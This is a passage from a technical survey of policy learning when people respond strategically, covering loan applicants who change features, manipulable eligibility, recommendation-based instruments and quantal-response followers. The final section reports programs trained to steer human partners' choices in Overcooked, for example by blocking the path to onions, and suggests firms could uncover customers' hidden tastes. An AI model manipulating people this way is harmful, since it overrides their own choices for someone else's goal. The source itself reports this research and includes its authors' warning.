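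Suppose the fitted median of $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\sigma$ is 1. Under the old policy, about 39% of the refused applicants in the example make the far change, 27% make the near one and 34% do nothing. A new policy would approve people 10% of the time with their original features, 50% after the near change and 90% after the far one. The cutoffs for $\alpha$ move to 0.2 and 0.4, and the predicted shares become 50%, 26% and 24%. The bank can calculate these shares without trying the new policy on anyone.

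The value of a policy then splits into parts that the bank can estimate separately. With $a_0$ for the first decision and $a_1$ for the final one,

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{x_0,a_0,x_1,a_1} D(x_0)\,p_\pi(a_0\mid x_0)\;p_\pi(x_1\mid x_0,a_0)$$
$$\qquad\qquad\times\;p_\pi(a_1\mid x_1,x_0,a_0)\;\mathbb E[r\mid x_1,a_1].$$

The distribution of original features, $D$, does not depend on the policy, and the bank can estimate it from the first applications. The bank's own policy determines the probabilities of both decisions. The term $p_\pi(x_1\mid x_0,a_0)$ describes how applicants change their features after the first decision, and comes from the cost model. The last term is the expected profit, which the bank learns from past loans.

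Suppose an approved loan breaks even at the applicant's original features, earns 4 after the near change, and earns 10 after the far change. The new policy is then worth about 4.5 per applicant. An analyst who assumed that applicants would change their features as often as they did under the old policy would estimate about 3.6.

The estimator itself is a doubly robust one of the usual form, with the movement built in. If $\hat\mu(x_1,a_1)$ is the predicted profit, it is

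$$\hat V(\pi)=\sum_{x_0,a_0,x_1,a_1}\hat p_\pi(x_0,a_0,x_1,a_1)\,\hat\mu(x_1,a_1)\;+\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\left(r_i-\hat\mu(x_{1,i},a_{1,i})\right),$$

$$w_i=\frac{\hat p_\pi(a_{0,i},x_{1,i},a_{1,i}\mid x_{0,i})}{\hat p_{\pi_0}(a_{0,i},x_{1,i},a_{1,i}\mid x_{0,i})}.$$

The weight is the probability of the applicant's whole path under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. In the example, the path of being refused, making the far change and then getting the loan has probability $0.8\times0.39\times0.8\approx0.25$ under the old policy and $0.9\times0.5\times0.9\approx0.41$ under the new one, so a record of it counts about 1.6 times. An ordinary log lacks the middle factor, so the weight can't be calculated from it.

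As the amount of data grows, the estimate converges to the true value if the movement probabilities are right and either the profit model is right or every path that the new policy can produce was also possible under the old one. The estimator has no protection against a wrong cost model, because both halves of the formula use it.

For the cost model, the proof requires a finite set of possible features, enough variety among the starting points, and some variation in the cutoffs faced by people with the same starting point. Under a single logging policy, the last condition means the bank must sometimes give different recommendations to identical applicants. This condition is probably stricter than necessary, because in the example the shares of people who choose the two changes already determine the median and spread of $\alpha$.

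### Tests on simulated borrowers

Vo and colleagues first simulated datasets of 1,000 to 11,000 applicants, 30 of each size. Every refused applicant got the same three recommended changes relative to their starting point. Weighting alone failed when the logging policy was so strict that some paths hardly ever occurred, and relying on the profit model alone failed when that model was wrong. The combined estimator's errors shrank towards zero in both situations, but it produced wrong values when given the wrong parameters for the distribution of $\alpha$.

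They then used the German Credit dataset, which has records of 1,000 borrowers, and produced another 200,000 similar records with a generative model. Applicants could change 8 of 18 features, and each refused applicant got the three single-feature changes with the highest ratio of approval chance to distance. The estimates again converged, with datasets of up to 190,000 applicants.

In both experiments, the researchers simulated the responses from the same kind of model they then fitted, so convergence confirms the mathematics but gives no information about real borrowers. They also compared their estimator with the same estimator under wrong parameters, and did not measure how much a bank would gain by using it instead of an ordinary doubly robust estimator that ignores adaptation.

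Another test included 1,000 applicants who broke the model's rules by switching to a random set of features when they found none of the recommendations worthwhile. The bias shrank as the dataset grew, but so did these applicants' share of the data, because their number stayed at 1,000. If a fixed percentage of real applicants behaved this way, more data would not remove the bias. The bank can recognise such applicants because they return with features it never recommended, and the method excludes them when fitting the cost model. The researchers acknowledge that this exclusion creates another bias, since people who reject every recommendation tend to have high costs.

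### Offers, distances and outcomes

The assumption that applicants consider only the options the bank shows them is strong. Real applicants might do half of what the bank recommends, combine two recommendations or go to another lender. Vo and colleagues answer that a bank can survey people about their preferences and offer more recommendations, and that stating the approval chances removes much of the guesswork. The Kenyan experiment somewhat supports the last point, since most responses in the wrong direction came from people who could not see the rule, but it doesn't show that people consider only the options they are shown.

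The first application may also stop showing people's original features. If refused applicants tell others what the bank recommended, later applicants can make those changes before they first apply. The bank would then record their changed features as original. This seems likely in lending, where people have money at stake and time to ask around.

The model is also inconsistent about applicants who change nothing. A refused applicant who changes nothing stays refused, but the choice rule still values this option at the old approval chance, which is 0.2 in the example. If applicants understand that the refusal is final, changing nothing is worth 0 to them, and they will make the near change for any $\alpha$ between 0.15 and 0.5. A bank that used the range from 0.15 to 0.3 would underestimate applicants' costs.

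The bank also has to know the distances. If it believed that the far change in the example was at distance 2, when it is really at 3, it would calculate that people with $\alpha$ below 0.3 should make the far change and everyone else should stay the same. The near change would never be the best option, yet 27% of refused applicants make it. The method treats such observations as uninformative, so the error would go unnoticed unless someone counted them. The Kenyan researchers needed months of paid challenges to measure costs of this kind. A single $\alpha$ per person also cannot represent one applicant who finds it easy to save but hard to pay off debt and another who finds the opposite. Vo and colleagues mention separate sensitivities for each feature as an extension, but note that this would make the movement much harder to calculate.

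For the opening example, the most important assumption is that profit depends only on the changed features, the decision, and noise unrelated to either. Gaming violates this assumption, so given the log from that example and a correct forecast of who moves, the estimator would return 7.5 even if the true value were 2.5.

Local disclosure lets the bank check this assumption by comparing approved applicants who have the same final features but started from different ones. If those who changed their features repay less often, the assumption is wrong, and the bank could let its profit model depend on $x_0$ as well. The researchers suggest a related approach, inferring each applicant's hidden type from their choices and using it to help predict profit, but they have not worked it out.

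### Learning from several policies

A bank that cannot see applicants' original features can instead try several policies and observe how the final features change. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* takes this approach, and it too assumes that people improve when they adapt. In its loan example, applicants sell risky shares and hold more cash, which makes them less likely to default.

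The method divides the features into fixed ones, such as age, and a few that people can change, which may take only a small number of values. It assumes that applicants consider only their approval chances at each of these values, given their fixed features. With five savings brackets, an applicant sees the policy as a list of five approval probabilities. A classifier learns to predict from this list which bracket the applicant will report. It needs neither a cost function nor applicants' original features, and it can handle people who respond at random. The bank can encourage this simple behaviour by using brackets, because anyone who works to move up will stop at the bottom of a bracket.

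To improve the policy, the learner follows the gradient of its value. If $\tau(x)$ is the expected gain from approving someone with final features $x$, and $p_\pi(x)$ is how often those features occur under the policy, then

$$\nabla V(\pi)=\mathbb E\left[\tau(x)\,\nabla\pi(x)+\pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\nabla\log p_\pi(x)\right].$$

The first term accounts for whom the bank approves, and the second for how applicants change. Ordinary policy learning uses only the first term and ends up near the *cutoff rule*, which approves everyone with a positive $\tau(x)$. In simulations with five levels of the changeable feature, the cutoff rule had a value of 2.92, even though it used the true gains. Learning with the full gradient raised the value to 5.23, and 74% of applicants changed their feature, compared with 38% under the cutoff rule. The cutoff rule does worse because it gives applicants who would be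 approved anyway no reason to improve.

To use this method, the bank has to deploy policies that it knows are imperfect. In the simulation, the learner tried a new policy in each of 30 rounds before it started to use the classifier. The method also requires that fixed features affect people's responses only through the list of probabilities, so two applicants of different ages who face the same list must respond alike on average. Vo and colleagues instead allow cost sensitivity to depend on the original features.

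### Why one randomised test is not enough

Companies often evaluate a treatment, such as a discount, with an A/B test, giving it to a random half of their customers and comparing the results. Munro (2020), in *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents*, shows why this fails when people can change the behaviour that the company uses to choose whom to treat. He cites a study by Zhang and colleagues of a promotion on Alibaba, which gave discounts to customers who had left a product in their cart for 24 hours. Customers then increasingly left products in their carts that they might otherwise have bought immediately.

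An earlier version of the work, *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic* (2022), gives a numerical example. Half of the customers always buy, for a profit of \$10 without a coupon and \$5 with one. The other half are reluctant. They never buy without a coupon and buy 75% of the time with one, for a profit of \$5. Reluctant customers always leave the product in the cart. The others leave it there only to get a coupon. Given their costs of waiting, the share who do so is proportional to the chance of getting a coupon and reaches half when a coupon is certain.

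If the seller hands out coupons at random, customers have no reason to leave the product in the cart just to get one. A coupon raises the average profit by \$3.75 among customers who leave the product in the cart and lowers it by \$5 among the others. Based on this test, the seller should give a coupon to everyone who leaves the product in the cart, for an expected profit of \$6.875 per customer. But under the new rule, half of the regular buyers leave the product in the cart and wait for a coupon, so the actual profit is \$5.625 per customer.

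A second test under the new rule would not correct the mistake. A coupon still raises the average profit from the people who now wait by \$0.83, so the seller would conclude that all of them should get one. Yet giving them a coupon with probability $p$ brings a profit of

$$5+1.875\,p-1.25\,p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=0.75$, where it equals \$5.703. The lower chance makes waiting less attractive to regular buyers, and this is worth more than the lost sales to reluctant ones. To find the best $p$, the seller has to know how many people stop pretending when the chance falls, and no test in which everyone faces the same rule measures that.

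This problem disappears when the people who respond are the ones the learner wants to treat. In Munro's other example, a company offers a product upgrade to customers who have completed a course. The offer leads more of the expert customers to take the course, and they are the ones who benefit from the upgrade. The best rule is then to offer the upgrade to everyone who completes the course.

Munro proposes announcing a rule, observing the average profit from a batch of applicants, and repeating with another rule. A statistical method called Bayesian optimisation picks each new rule, choosing ones that look promising or whose profit is still very uncertain. The method assumes only that small changes in the rule cause small changes in profit, so it works whether applicants game the rule or really improve. That would suit a bank that doesn't know which to expect. But each trial gives only one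 noisy measurement of profit, and the number of trials needed can grow quickly with the number of applicant categories.

To study real behaviour, Munro surveyed 316 people online in each of two waves. The survey asked people whether they liked mathematics and then gave them an optional equation to solve. Among those who did not like mathematics, 29% solved it when there was no reward for a correct answer and 48% solved it when there was a \$1 bonus. Among those who liked mathematics, the share rose from 56% to 71%. The bonus therefore made the equation a less reliable guide for a planner who wanted to give calculators to people who like mathematics. In a simulation based on these responses, the best rule rewarded a correct answer only 64% of the time.

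### Applicants who compete for limited places

So far, one person's chance of approval has not depended on what others did. If the bank can afford to lend to only half of its applicants, the movers in the opening example compete with the original savers. Three quarters of applicants now have high savings, and each of them gets a loan with probability 2/3. Under improvement, the bank earns 5 per applicant, no more than it would have earned if nobody had moved. Under gaming, it earns about 1.67. Moving also becomes less attractive, so fewer people may try next time, which would raise the chance of approval again.

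Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, study this feedback with the example of a college that admits a fixed share of applicants. The college computes a weighted score from grades and test results. Students know the weights and last year's cutoff, and they decide how much effort to put in based on both. Their effort determines this year's cutoff, and the next class responds to that. Under certain conditions the cutoff stabilizes, and the college wants the weights that work best at the stable cutoff.

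A change in the weights then affects how students prepare and who scores well at a given cutoff, and it also moves the cutoff. To measure both effects, the college tells each applicant a slightly different, randomly chosen version of the weights and the cutoff, and applies that version to them. It then uses regression to estimate how outcomes and scores respond to these small differences. Because the differences average to zero across the whole class, the cutoff stays close to where it would have been.

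The conditions are demanding. The cost of changing a feature must rise smoothly and steeply enough, and students must have imperfect control over their results. Without this noise, many would aim exactly at last year's cutoff and abruptly give up when it rose too far, and the cutoff might never settle. Each class must also look only at the previous year. A bank using the method would have to quote different lending criteria to different people, which regulators might not accept.

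Sahoo and Wager tested the method with data on 14,915 American students, which they condensed into eight types with assumed costs of effort. The simulated college admitted 30% of applicants, and its goal was to maximise the time they later spent in higher education. A rule that ignored students' responses scored 4.02, one that allowed for responses but ignored competition scored 5.10, and the full method scored 5.95. When the goal was based on academic performance, the scores were much closer, at 2.68, 2.65 and 2.77. The simulations used a million students in each of 50 rounds, far more than any college has. The best rule for time in higher education also favoured students from richer families, who could raise their grades more easily in the simulation and tended to stay in education longer.

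### Eligibility that people can manipulate

*Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) studies pure gaming, which Vo and colleagues exclude. A lender or public agency offers a subsidised programme that helps people build a credit history, and wants to admit those who would benefit. An applicant can improve their credit record by becoming an authorised user of someone else's old credit card. This may make them eligible, but it does not change how much the programme would help them.

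An applicant who does not originally qualify games the rule if doing so costs no more than getting in is worth to them. The programme's total benefit therefore changes by the sum of the benefits, positive or negative, from admitting these applicants. In the opening example, they make up a quarter of all applicants, and the bank loses 10 on each of them. The change is −2.5 per applicant, which accounts for the fall from 5 to 2.5.

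If everyone can raise their score equally far, the remedy is to raise the bar by the same amount, as in the earlier example of a pass mark raised from 50 to 60. Here the score measures the expected benefit, so the bar rises from 0 to $\rho$, the most by which anyone is willing to raise their score. Bong derives $\rho$ for quadratic costs: when changing the features by a distance $z$ costs $\lambda z^2/2$, and the score is linear in the features with weights $\beta$,

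$$\rho=\sqrt{2/\lambda}\;\lVert\beta\rVert .$$

No single score cutoff is right for every group when some groups can game their scores more easily than others. In one simulation, the three groups could raise their scores by 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35. The best possible benefit per person was about 0.298, and the table shows how close different lending rules came to it.

| Rule | Average bar | Total benefit | Loss from admitting people it harms | Loss from excluding people it helps | Loss in the worst-off group |
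|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore gaming | 0 | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.168 |
| Maximise total benefit | 0.773 | 0.285 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Admit nobody who would be harmed | 0.901 | 0.283 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.073 |
| Minimise the worst group's loss | 0.625 | 0.277 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| Separate bar for each group | varies | 0.297 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

Each correction recovers most of the loss, so the choice between them mainly determines who bears the rest. The strictest common bar protects people from a programme that would harm them, but it excludes people in the third group who would benefit and cannot clear it by gaming. Separate bars avoid this conflict but may be illegal.

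The simulation assumed that the costs of gaming were known. The learner can also estimate $\rho$ by observing which applicants are approved under a fixed, known rule, and this worked nearly as well in a separate simulation with 1,200 such observations. But an estimate made for one scoring rule does not apply to another, and if people respond with some randomness, no single $\rho$ fits the data. The learner also needs data from before anyone had a reason to game the rule, to learn how the benefit depends on people's original features.

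### What the learner must have

The methods differ most in the data they need and in whether profit or benefit may depend on the features people started with.

| Method | What the learner must observe | What it must know or assume | Outcomes depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Original and final features under one policy | Distances, the form of the cost distribution, and that people choose only from the menu | Final features |
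| *Practical Performative Policy Learning* | Final features under many policies | Which features people can change, and that they look only at their own approval chances | Final features |
| Munro | Average profit under many policies | That profit changes smoothly with the policy | Either |
| Sahoo and Wager | Responses to small individual variations of a policy, over many rounds | Smooth costs, enough noise, and that people respond to the last cutoff | The applicant's original type |
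| Bong | Benefits by original features | The costs of gaming, or responses to a fixed rule | Original features |

Only the method of Vo and colleagues estimates the value of a new policy from data logged under a single old policy. A bank that has published its criteria for years and stored only final applications cannot use it, because the bank has no record of applicants' original features. If the bank already lets refused customers reapply, it could start by storing both applications and the advice it gave in between. Those records would also let it compare repayment by movers and original savers before relying on a forecast like the 7.5 in the opening example.

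## Customers who do not follow recommendations

A shop recommends one product and the customer buys another. The shop knows both, but it doesn't know the taste that led her to ignore the advice, and that taste may also affect how much the shop earns from her. For example, a bargain hunter may order more than the shop suggested and then return some of it. Here the customer's taste affects profit directly, whereas in the lending models the applicant's private cost affected profit only through the features she ended up with.

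The strategic Markov decision process of Yu and colleagues describes such cases. At each stage $h$:

1. The firm sees a state $s_h$, such as its stock level, and recommends $a_h$.
2. A new customer with private type $i_h$ arrives and takes the action $b_h$ that brings her the largest immediate benefit.
3. The firm records an observation $o_h$. In a shop this is the purchase itself, but a patient in a clinical trial may misreport which drug she took.
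4. The firm earns $r_h=R(s_h,a_h,o_h)+g_h$.
5. The state changes to $s_{h+1}=G(s_h,a_h,o_h)+\xi_h$.

The terms $g_h$ and $\xi_h$ are random and depend on the customer's type. The log contains the states, recommendations, observations and rewards, but not the types. The firm wants to use $K$ recorded sequences to find the best recommendation policy for a target population, which may differ from the customers in the log.

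### Why a longer log does not help

Suppose a shop tosses a coin to decide whether to recommend a large order ($a=+1$) or a small one ($a=-1$). Half of the customers are bargain hunters ($i=+1$), who order one unit more than recommended, and the other half are cautious ($i=-1$) and order one unit less. Each extra unit earns the shop 1, but bargain hunters cost it 1 in returns and cautious customers save it 1. Measured from their averages, the order is $o=a+i$ and the profit is $r=o-i$. The four combinations of $a$ and $i$ are equally common.

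| Recommendation | Type (hidden) | Order | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

An analyst who compares orders with profits finds an average profit of −1 for orders of −2, 0 for orders of 0, and 1 for orders of 2. A line with slope 0.5 fits these averages perfectly, so the analyst concludes that an extra unit earns 0.5, half of its true effect. The estimate is too low because the largest orders all come from bargain hunters, whose returns cancel part of the profit. A million records would reduce the noise in these averages but would not correct the estimate.

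Adding the recommendation to the regression makes the error worse. Profit does not vary with the order within each recommendation, so the analyst would conclude that order size has no effect. Model-based offline learning normally takes this approach, fitting the reward to everything logged about the situation. The approach fails because the type confounds the order and the profit. Yu and colleagues note that in the worst case the resulting loss stays above a fixed level however much data the learner has.

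### Recommendations as an instrument

The coin tosses offer a way out. An *instrumental variable*, or instrument, is a source of variation that affects the suspected cause, is unrelated to the hidden confounder, and affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. The shop's recommendation meets all three conditions. Both recommendations reach the same mix of customers, so any difference in average profit between them must come from the orders. Moving from a small recommendation to a large one raises the average order by 2 and the average profit by 2. The effect of an extra unit is the ratio,

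$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,r)}{\operatorname{cov}(a,o)}=\frac{1}{1}=1 .$$

Medical researchers have long used this idea in trials where patients refuse the treatment assigned to them. *Efficient Adaptive Experimentation with Noncompliance* (2025) describes random assignment as the usual instrument when researchers cannot or should not force a treatment on anyone. Yu and colleagues observe that an offline learner already has such an instrument in the logged actions of its own earlier policy.

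The condition that the recommendation affects profit only through the order is easy to violate. Suppose the page with the large recommendation also advertises gift cards, which adds 0.5 to the profit when $a=+1$ and subtracts 0.5 when $a=-1$. The ratio becomes 1.5, and the shop could not detect the mistake from the log. The model allows $R$ to depend on the recommendation as well as the order, but no method could separate the two effects with data like these. The shop would need states that differ in how strongly customers respond to the same recommendation, and it would have to assume that the gift cards earn the same in all of them.

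### From an instrument to a policy

The ratio works for one number. Yu and colleagues' algorithm, PLAN (pessimistic policy learning with algorithmic instruments), applies the same principle to reward and transition functions of almost any form. It starts from two *conditional moment equations*:

$$\mathbb E\left[r_h-R(s_h,a_h,o_h)\mid s_h,a_h\right]=0,$$
$$\mathbb E\left[s_{h+1}-G(s_h,a_h,o_h)\mid s_h,a_h\right]=0 .$$

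The true functions may be wrong for individual customers, but their errors must average to zero for every combination of state and recommendation. In the shop, a candidate $R=\theta o$ has error $r-\theta o=(1-\theta)a-\theta i$. The average error for a given recommendation is $(1-\theta)a$, which is zero only if $\theta=1$.

A natural loss to minimise is the square of this average, $(1-\theta)^2$. But if there are many states, each may occur only once in the log, and then we can't average the errors before squaring. Squaring the individual errors gives $(1-\theta)^2+\theta^2$, which is smallest at $\theta=0.5$, the same wrong answer that ordinary regression gives.

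PLAN avoids this with a *minimax* loss. It introduces a test function $f$ that depends only on the state and the recommendation, and defines the loss of a candidate $R$ as

$$L(R)=\max_f\left\{2\,\mathbb E\left[(r-R)\,f(s,a)\right]-\mathbb E\left[f(s,a)^2\right]\right\}.$$

Both expectations are now averages over single records. In the shop example, setting $f(a)=ca$ makes the expression $2c(1-\theta)-c^2$. Its maximum is at $c=1-\theta$, where it equals the original loss, $(1-\theta)^2$. A candidate has a low loss if no test function correlates with its errors.

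PLAN then keeps every reward and transition function whose loss is close to the lowest. In the shop, these might be the slopes from 0.9 to 1.1. For each of them, it calculates the average reward and the next state that each recommendation would bring among the target customers. This removes the individual customer from the model and leaves an ordinary decision process. Finally, PLAN uses these models to choose a policy pessimistically.

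Suppose the shop opens in a new city, where customers respond three times as strongly to recommendations, so that $o=3a+i$. Large recommendations now require a promotion that costs 4. With slope $\theta$, the average profit, again measured from a fixed baseline, is $3\theta-4$ after a large recommendation and $-3\theta$ after a small one. For slopes between 0.9 and 1.1, the lowest averages are −1.3 and −3.3, so PLAN recommends large orders. This is correct because the true averages are −1 and −3. The analyst with the slope of 0.5 would expect −2.5 and −1.5, and would recommend small orders.

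Yu and colleagues prove that the value of PLAN's policy falls short of the best possible value by an amount of order

$$\frac{C\,\tau}{\sqrt K},$$

if one leaves out factors for the number of stages and the complexity of the functions. Four times as many recorded sequences therefore halve the bound. The proof also needs candidate functions that include the true ones, or else the bound gains a term for the approximation error.

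The number $C$ measures coverage, in the sense that a candidate's average squared error in the situations the best policy would produce among the target customers is at most $C^2$ times its average squared error in the log. As in the guarantees for ordinary pessimism, the log has to cover only the best policy, but here it has to cover the observations as well as the states and actions. If people in the new city place orders of a size that the log does not contain, the log may be of little use for estimating what those orders earn.

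The other number, $\tau$, measures how *ill-posed* the problem is, meaning how much harder the hidden types make it. For the linear candidates in the shop, $\tau^2$ is the average of $o^2$ divided by the average square of the part of $o$ that the recommendation predicts, which gives $2/1=2$. If customers mostly ignored the recommendations, with $o=0.1a+i$, $\tau^2$ would be $1.01/0.01=101$, and the shop would need about 50 times as much data for the same bound. So the method works for customers who don't follow recommendations, but only if the recommendations still influence them.

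### Exams and market forecasts

The same mathematics applies to some problems that don't look like recommendations. In *strategic regression*, which Harris and colleagues introduced and Yu and colleagues treat as a one-stage case, a school announces the weight $a$ that an exam will give a topic. A student with baseline ability $z$ chooses an effort $b$ to maximise $a(z+wb)-\tfrac12 b^2$, where $w$ is how much her score rises with effort. She picks $b=wa$ and scores $o=z+w^2a$. This response has the same form as the one in the Kenyan phone study.

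The school wants to know how strongly the score affects the student's overall result. The student's ability affects both, but the announced weights don't depend on it, so they can serve as the instrument. With $d$ topics, the loss from using PLAN's policy shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/K}$, up to logarithmic factors. A school that has announced the same weights every year has no instrument, however many exam results it has stored.

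In a *strategic bandit*, the learner acts twice. For example, a provider of stock market information publishes a forecast, clients trade in response, and the provider takes a second action after seeing their trades. The trades reflect the clients' types, and the second action depends on the trades, so only the forecast can serve as an instrument, and it has to serve for both the trades and the second action. Each distinct forecast supplies one moment equation, so a provider that has published only two kinds of forecast cannot estimate a reward function with more than two unknown parameters.

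### When the learner can do without the instrument

If the shop only wants the best recommendation for its existing customers, it can ignore the orders. The average profit is 1 after a large recommendation and −1 after a small one, and this comparison is correct because the coin tosses were random. *The Sample Complexity of Online Strategic Decision Making with Information Asymmetry*, which extends the model to a firm that learns while it operates, notes that the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning when the population doesn't change. The shop needs the instrument when its customers change. If it relied on the comparison from the old city, it would predict that large recommendations bring in an extra 2 in the new one, which is less than the promotion costs, when they would actually bring in an extra 6.

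Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, argues for choosing a goal, such as finding the best recommendation or the best treatment, before choosing an algorithm. The value of a recommendation includes whatever people do with it, while the value of a treatment is what would happen if everyone received it. In Della Penna's example, each patient needs one of two treatments with equal probability, and only the clinician can tell which. The recommendation "use your judgement" succeeds every time, while giving everyone the same treatment succeeds half the time. A learner that estimated only the effects of the treatments would find no difference between them and miss the best available policy.

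In this example, the effect of a treatment depends on the hidden type. Yu and colleagues' model rules this out, because it lets the type add a fixed amount to the profit but not change what an extra unit earns. Suppose instead that half of the customers follow the shop's recommendation exactly and an extra unit sold to them earns 2, while the other half ignore it and an extra unit sold to them earns nothing. The instrument gives an effect of 2, which is correct for the followers, but the average over all customers is 1. If the shop relied on this estimate in a new city where everyone follows recommendations, it would expect twice the gain it gets. Della Penna's algorithm, which learns online with a small number of contexts, also needs effects to be equal across types to estimate treatment effects. It checks whether the recommendations influence people enough, and reports a very wide interval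 when they don't.

To transfer what it has learned, the firm must also know about the new customers. Yu and colleagues assume that at the planning stage it knows the distribution of types in the target population, how each type responds to each recommendation, and how each type affects the reward directly. The online version still requires the first two. They argue that the best policy depends on these quantities and that no method could learn them without data from the target population. They suggest market research as a source. Market research could plausibly show what kinds of people live in the new city, but it is harder to find out how they would respond to recommendations that nobody has made there. The decision in the example depended on that response, since the promotion pays only if customers respond more than twice as strongly as before.

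### Customers who come back

The model assumes that each stage has a new, short-sighted customer, and that her type is independent of the types at other stages and of all states and recommendations up to her arrival. A repeat customer breaks both assumptions. She may turn down an offer today to get a better one next month, much as some listeners in the music study ignored songs they liked. She also has the same taste at every visit, so her types are not independent across stages.

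Recommendations are no longer a valid instrument if the firm personalises them and customers' tastes persist. Suppose the shop has learned from past orders who is a bargain hunter, and matches the recommendation to the type 80% of the time, so that bargain hunters mostly see large orders. The covariance between recommendation and type is now 0.6, and the ratio becomes $1/(1+0.6)=0.625$, close to the biased estimate from ordinary regression. With perfect matching it would be exactly 0.5. The 20% of mismatches can still be used to correct the estimate. Among customers with the same history, chance decides who gets which recommendation, so the ratio within each such group is 1 again. This correction requires the firm to have kept some randomness in its recommendations, and the learner to use only that part of the variation. PLAN's moment equations would also need to change, because a state that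 includes past orders now predicts the type.

Yu and colleagues say that a single person can satisfy the assumption if each stage concerns a different aspect of her, such as leadership and then technical skill in a series of job interviews. But the two may well be correlated. Repeat customers do make it easier to meet the requirement to know the target population, since the firm has observed them before.

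Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, drop the assumption that the agent is short-sighted. A firm deals with the same agent in every round, asks for her type and commits to a rule that depends on her report. She cares about future rounds and may misreport to mislead the firm. If the firm waits long enough before using what it learns, lying now benefits her only in the distant future. An agent who values each round 10% less than the one before gives a benefit 50 rounds away about 0.5% of its full weight. With this delay, she behaves almost as if she were short-sighted, and the firm's regret after $T$ rounds grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$.

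This works only if the agent discounts the future, and it still assumes that her type is drawn afresh in each round. It is also an online method, so a firm with an old log can't delay its reactions retroactively, although one that retrained its system once a year may have delayed them by accident. Theorists have long been pessimistic about learning when the other party's foresight is unrestricted. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) cites a well-known pricing result that a seller cannot learn effectively from a fully strategic buyer, but its own analysis of average cases finds that the party who sets the policy can still gain from learning.

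### Customers who choose with some randomness

The remaining assumption about behaviour is that customers always pick their best option. Chen, Wang and Yang (2023), in *Actions Speak What You Want*, replace it with a *quantal response*, under which better options are only more likely. A leader announces a policy $\pi$, and a short-sighted follower in state $s$ takes action $b$ with probability

$$\nu^\pi(b\mid s)=\frac{e^{\eta\, r^\pi(s,b)}}{\sum_{b'}e^{\eta\, r^\pi(s,b')}},$$

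where $r^\pi(s,b)$ is the follower's average payoff from $b$ under that policy. If $\eta$ is 0, the follower chooses at random, and as $\eta$ grows, the choice approaches the best response. The leader's best policy and the follower's response to it form a *quantal Stackelberg equilibrium*.

The leader never sees the follower's payoffs. The log contains the states, both parties' actions, the leader's rewards and the policies the leader announced. The learner uses this log to find the payoffs that make the follower's recorded choices most likely. It also keeps all payoffs that explain those choices nearly as well, then chooses a policy pessimistically.

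Chen and colleagues point out that this can fail if the leader announced only one policy, even when the log covers every state and action. At the bank that fully checked 90% of files, applicants to whom padding costs nothing get 1 more from padding than from honesty under a quick check and 2 less under a full check, so the average difference is $0.1\times1-0.9\times2=-1.7$. With $\eta=1$, about 15% of them pad their files. The bank can work back from the 15% to the −1.7, but other payoffs give the same average, for instance a loss of 1.7 from padding under either check. If the bank switches to quick checks only, the true payoffs imply that 73% will pad, and the alternative payoffs imply 15%. The bank could tell the two apart with records from a period with 50% full checks, when 38% would pad under the true payoffs and 15% under the alternative.

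The guarantee therefore requires that the announced policies vary and that the data cover the best policy's states and actions. Under these conditions, the leader's loss again shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded sequences. The learner has to know $\eta$, and part of the bound grows exponentially with $\eta$. The choices of a follower who almost never errs show which option is better but give little information about how much better. The method also extends to followers who plan ahead within a sequence, as long as they take the announced policy as fixed and don't try to influence what the leader learns.

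Random choice makes the model more realistic for people like the Kenyan phone users, whose responses were noisy. But Chen and colleagues drop private types, so all followers share the same payoffs. They also assume that the randomness in followers' choices has no direct effect on the leader's reward. In the shop, bargain hunters who order more by chance would then not return more goods, so that assumption would remove the confounding.

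### Learning to influence people

A firm that knows how customers respond can also try to change what they want to do. The clearest early experiments are in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where Hong, Levine and Dragan used a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which two players fetch ingredients, cook soup and deliver it. They recorded 20 games between pairs of people under the normal rules, and five in which one player had an extra task that the other didn't know about. They then trained a program on these records to pursue new goals, such as earning a double reward when its human partner delivers the soup.

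The program learned to put a plate on the counter next to its partner and walk away. The partner then dropped an onion and served the soup. Nobody had done this in the recorded games, but some players had put a plate down by mistake, and others had picked up a plate that happened to be near. The algorithm, conservative Q-learning, estimates the total reward that follows each action and lowers its estimates for actions outside the data. Situations with a plate near the partner had led to deliveries, so the algorithm gave a high value to those situations and to the action of putting a plate there. In 30 games per method and kitchen layout, played with ten people, the program scored higher than programs that copied the recorded players or had trained in simulation.

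In further experiments, Hong and colleagues had the program estimate its partner's current strategy from the last few moves. Soups made only from tomatoes earned double, and the program learned to block the way to the onions until its partner went for the tomatoes. It scored higher than a program that received the same history but was not trained to summarise it as a strategy. To check whether the gain came from influence, the researchers paired the programs with a scripted partner that always took onions. All programs then scored about the same, which suggests that the advantage depended on the partner's response. Scores with human partners also rose between the first and last 100 steps, but this is weaker evidence because no soup is ready at the start of a game and people improve with practice.

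In these games, the partner's strategy persists over time and depends on what the program has done, which Yu and colleagues' independence assumption rules out. Hong and colleagues offer no guarantee, and their method works only if the partner's recent moves reveal the strategy. Their partners had no reason to hide it, but a customer has reason to hide hers if she expects to pay more once the firm knows her taste. Hong and colleagues also warn that influence towards the wrong objective can harm people, and give recommender systems as an example.

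Later work has tried to learn more about the other person. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) trains a model of partners' strategies on recorded games between programs, which is meant to help it adapt to people it has never seen. The robots in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) choose actions that lead people into situations where their behaviour reveals their goal. A firm could use the same idea to uncover a customer's private type instead of working around it.

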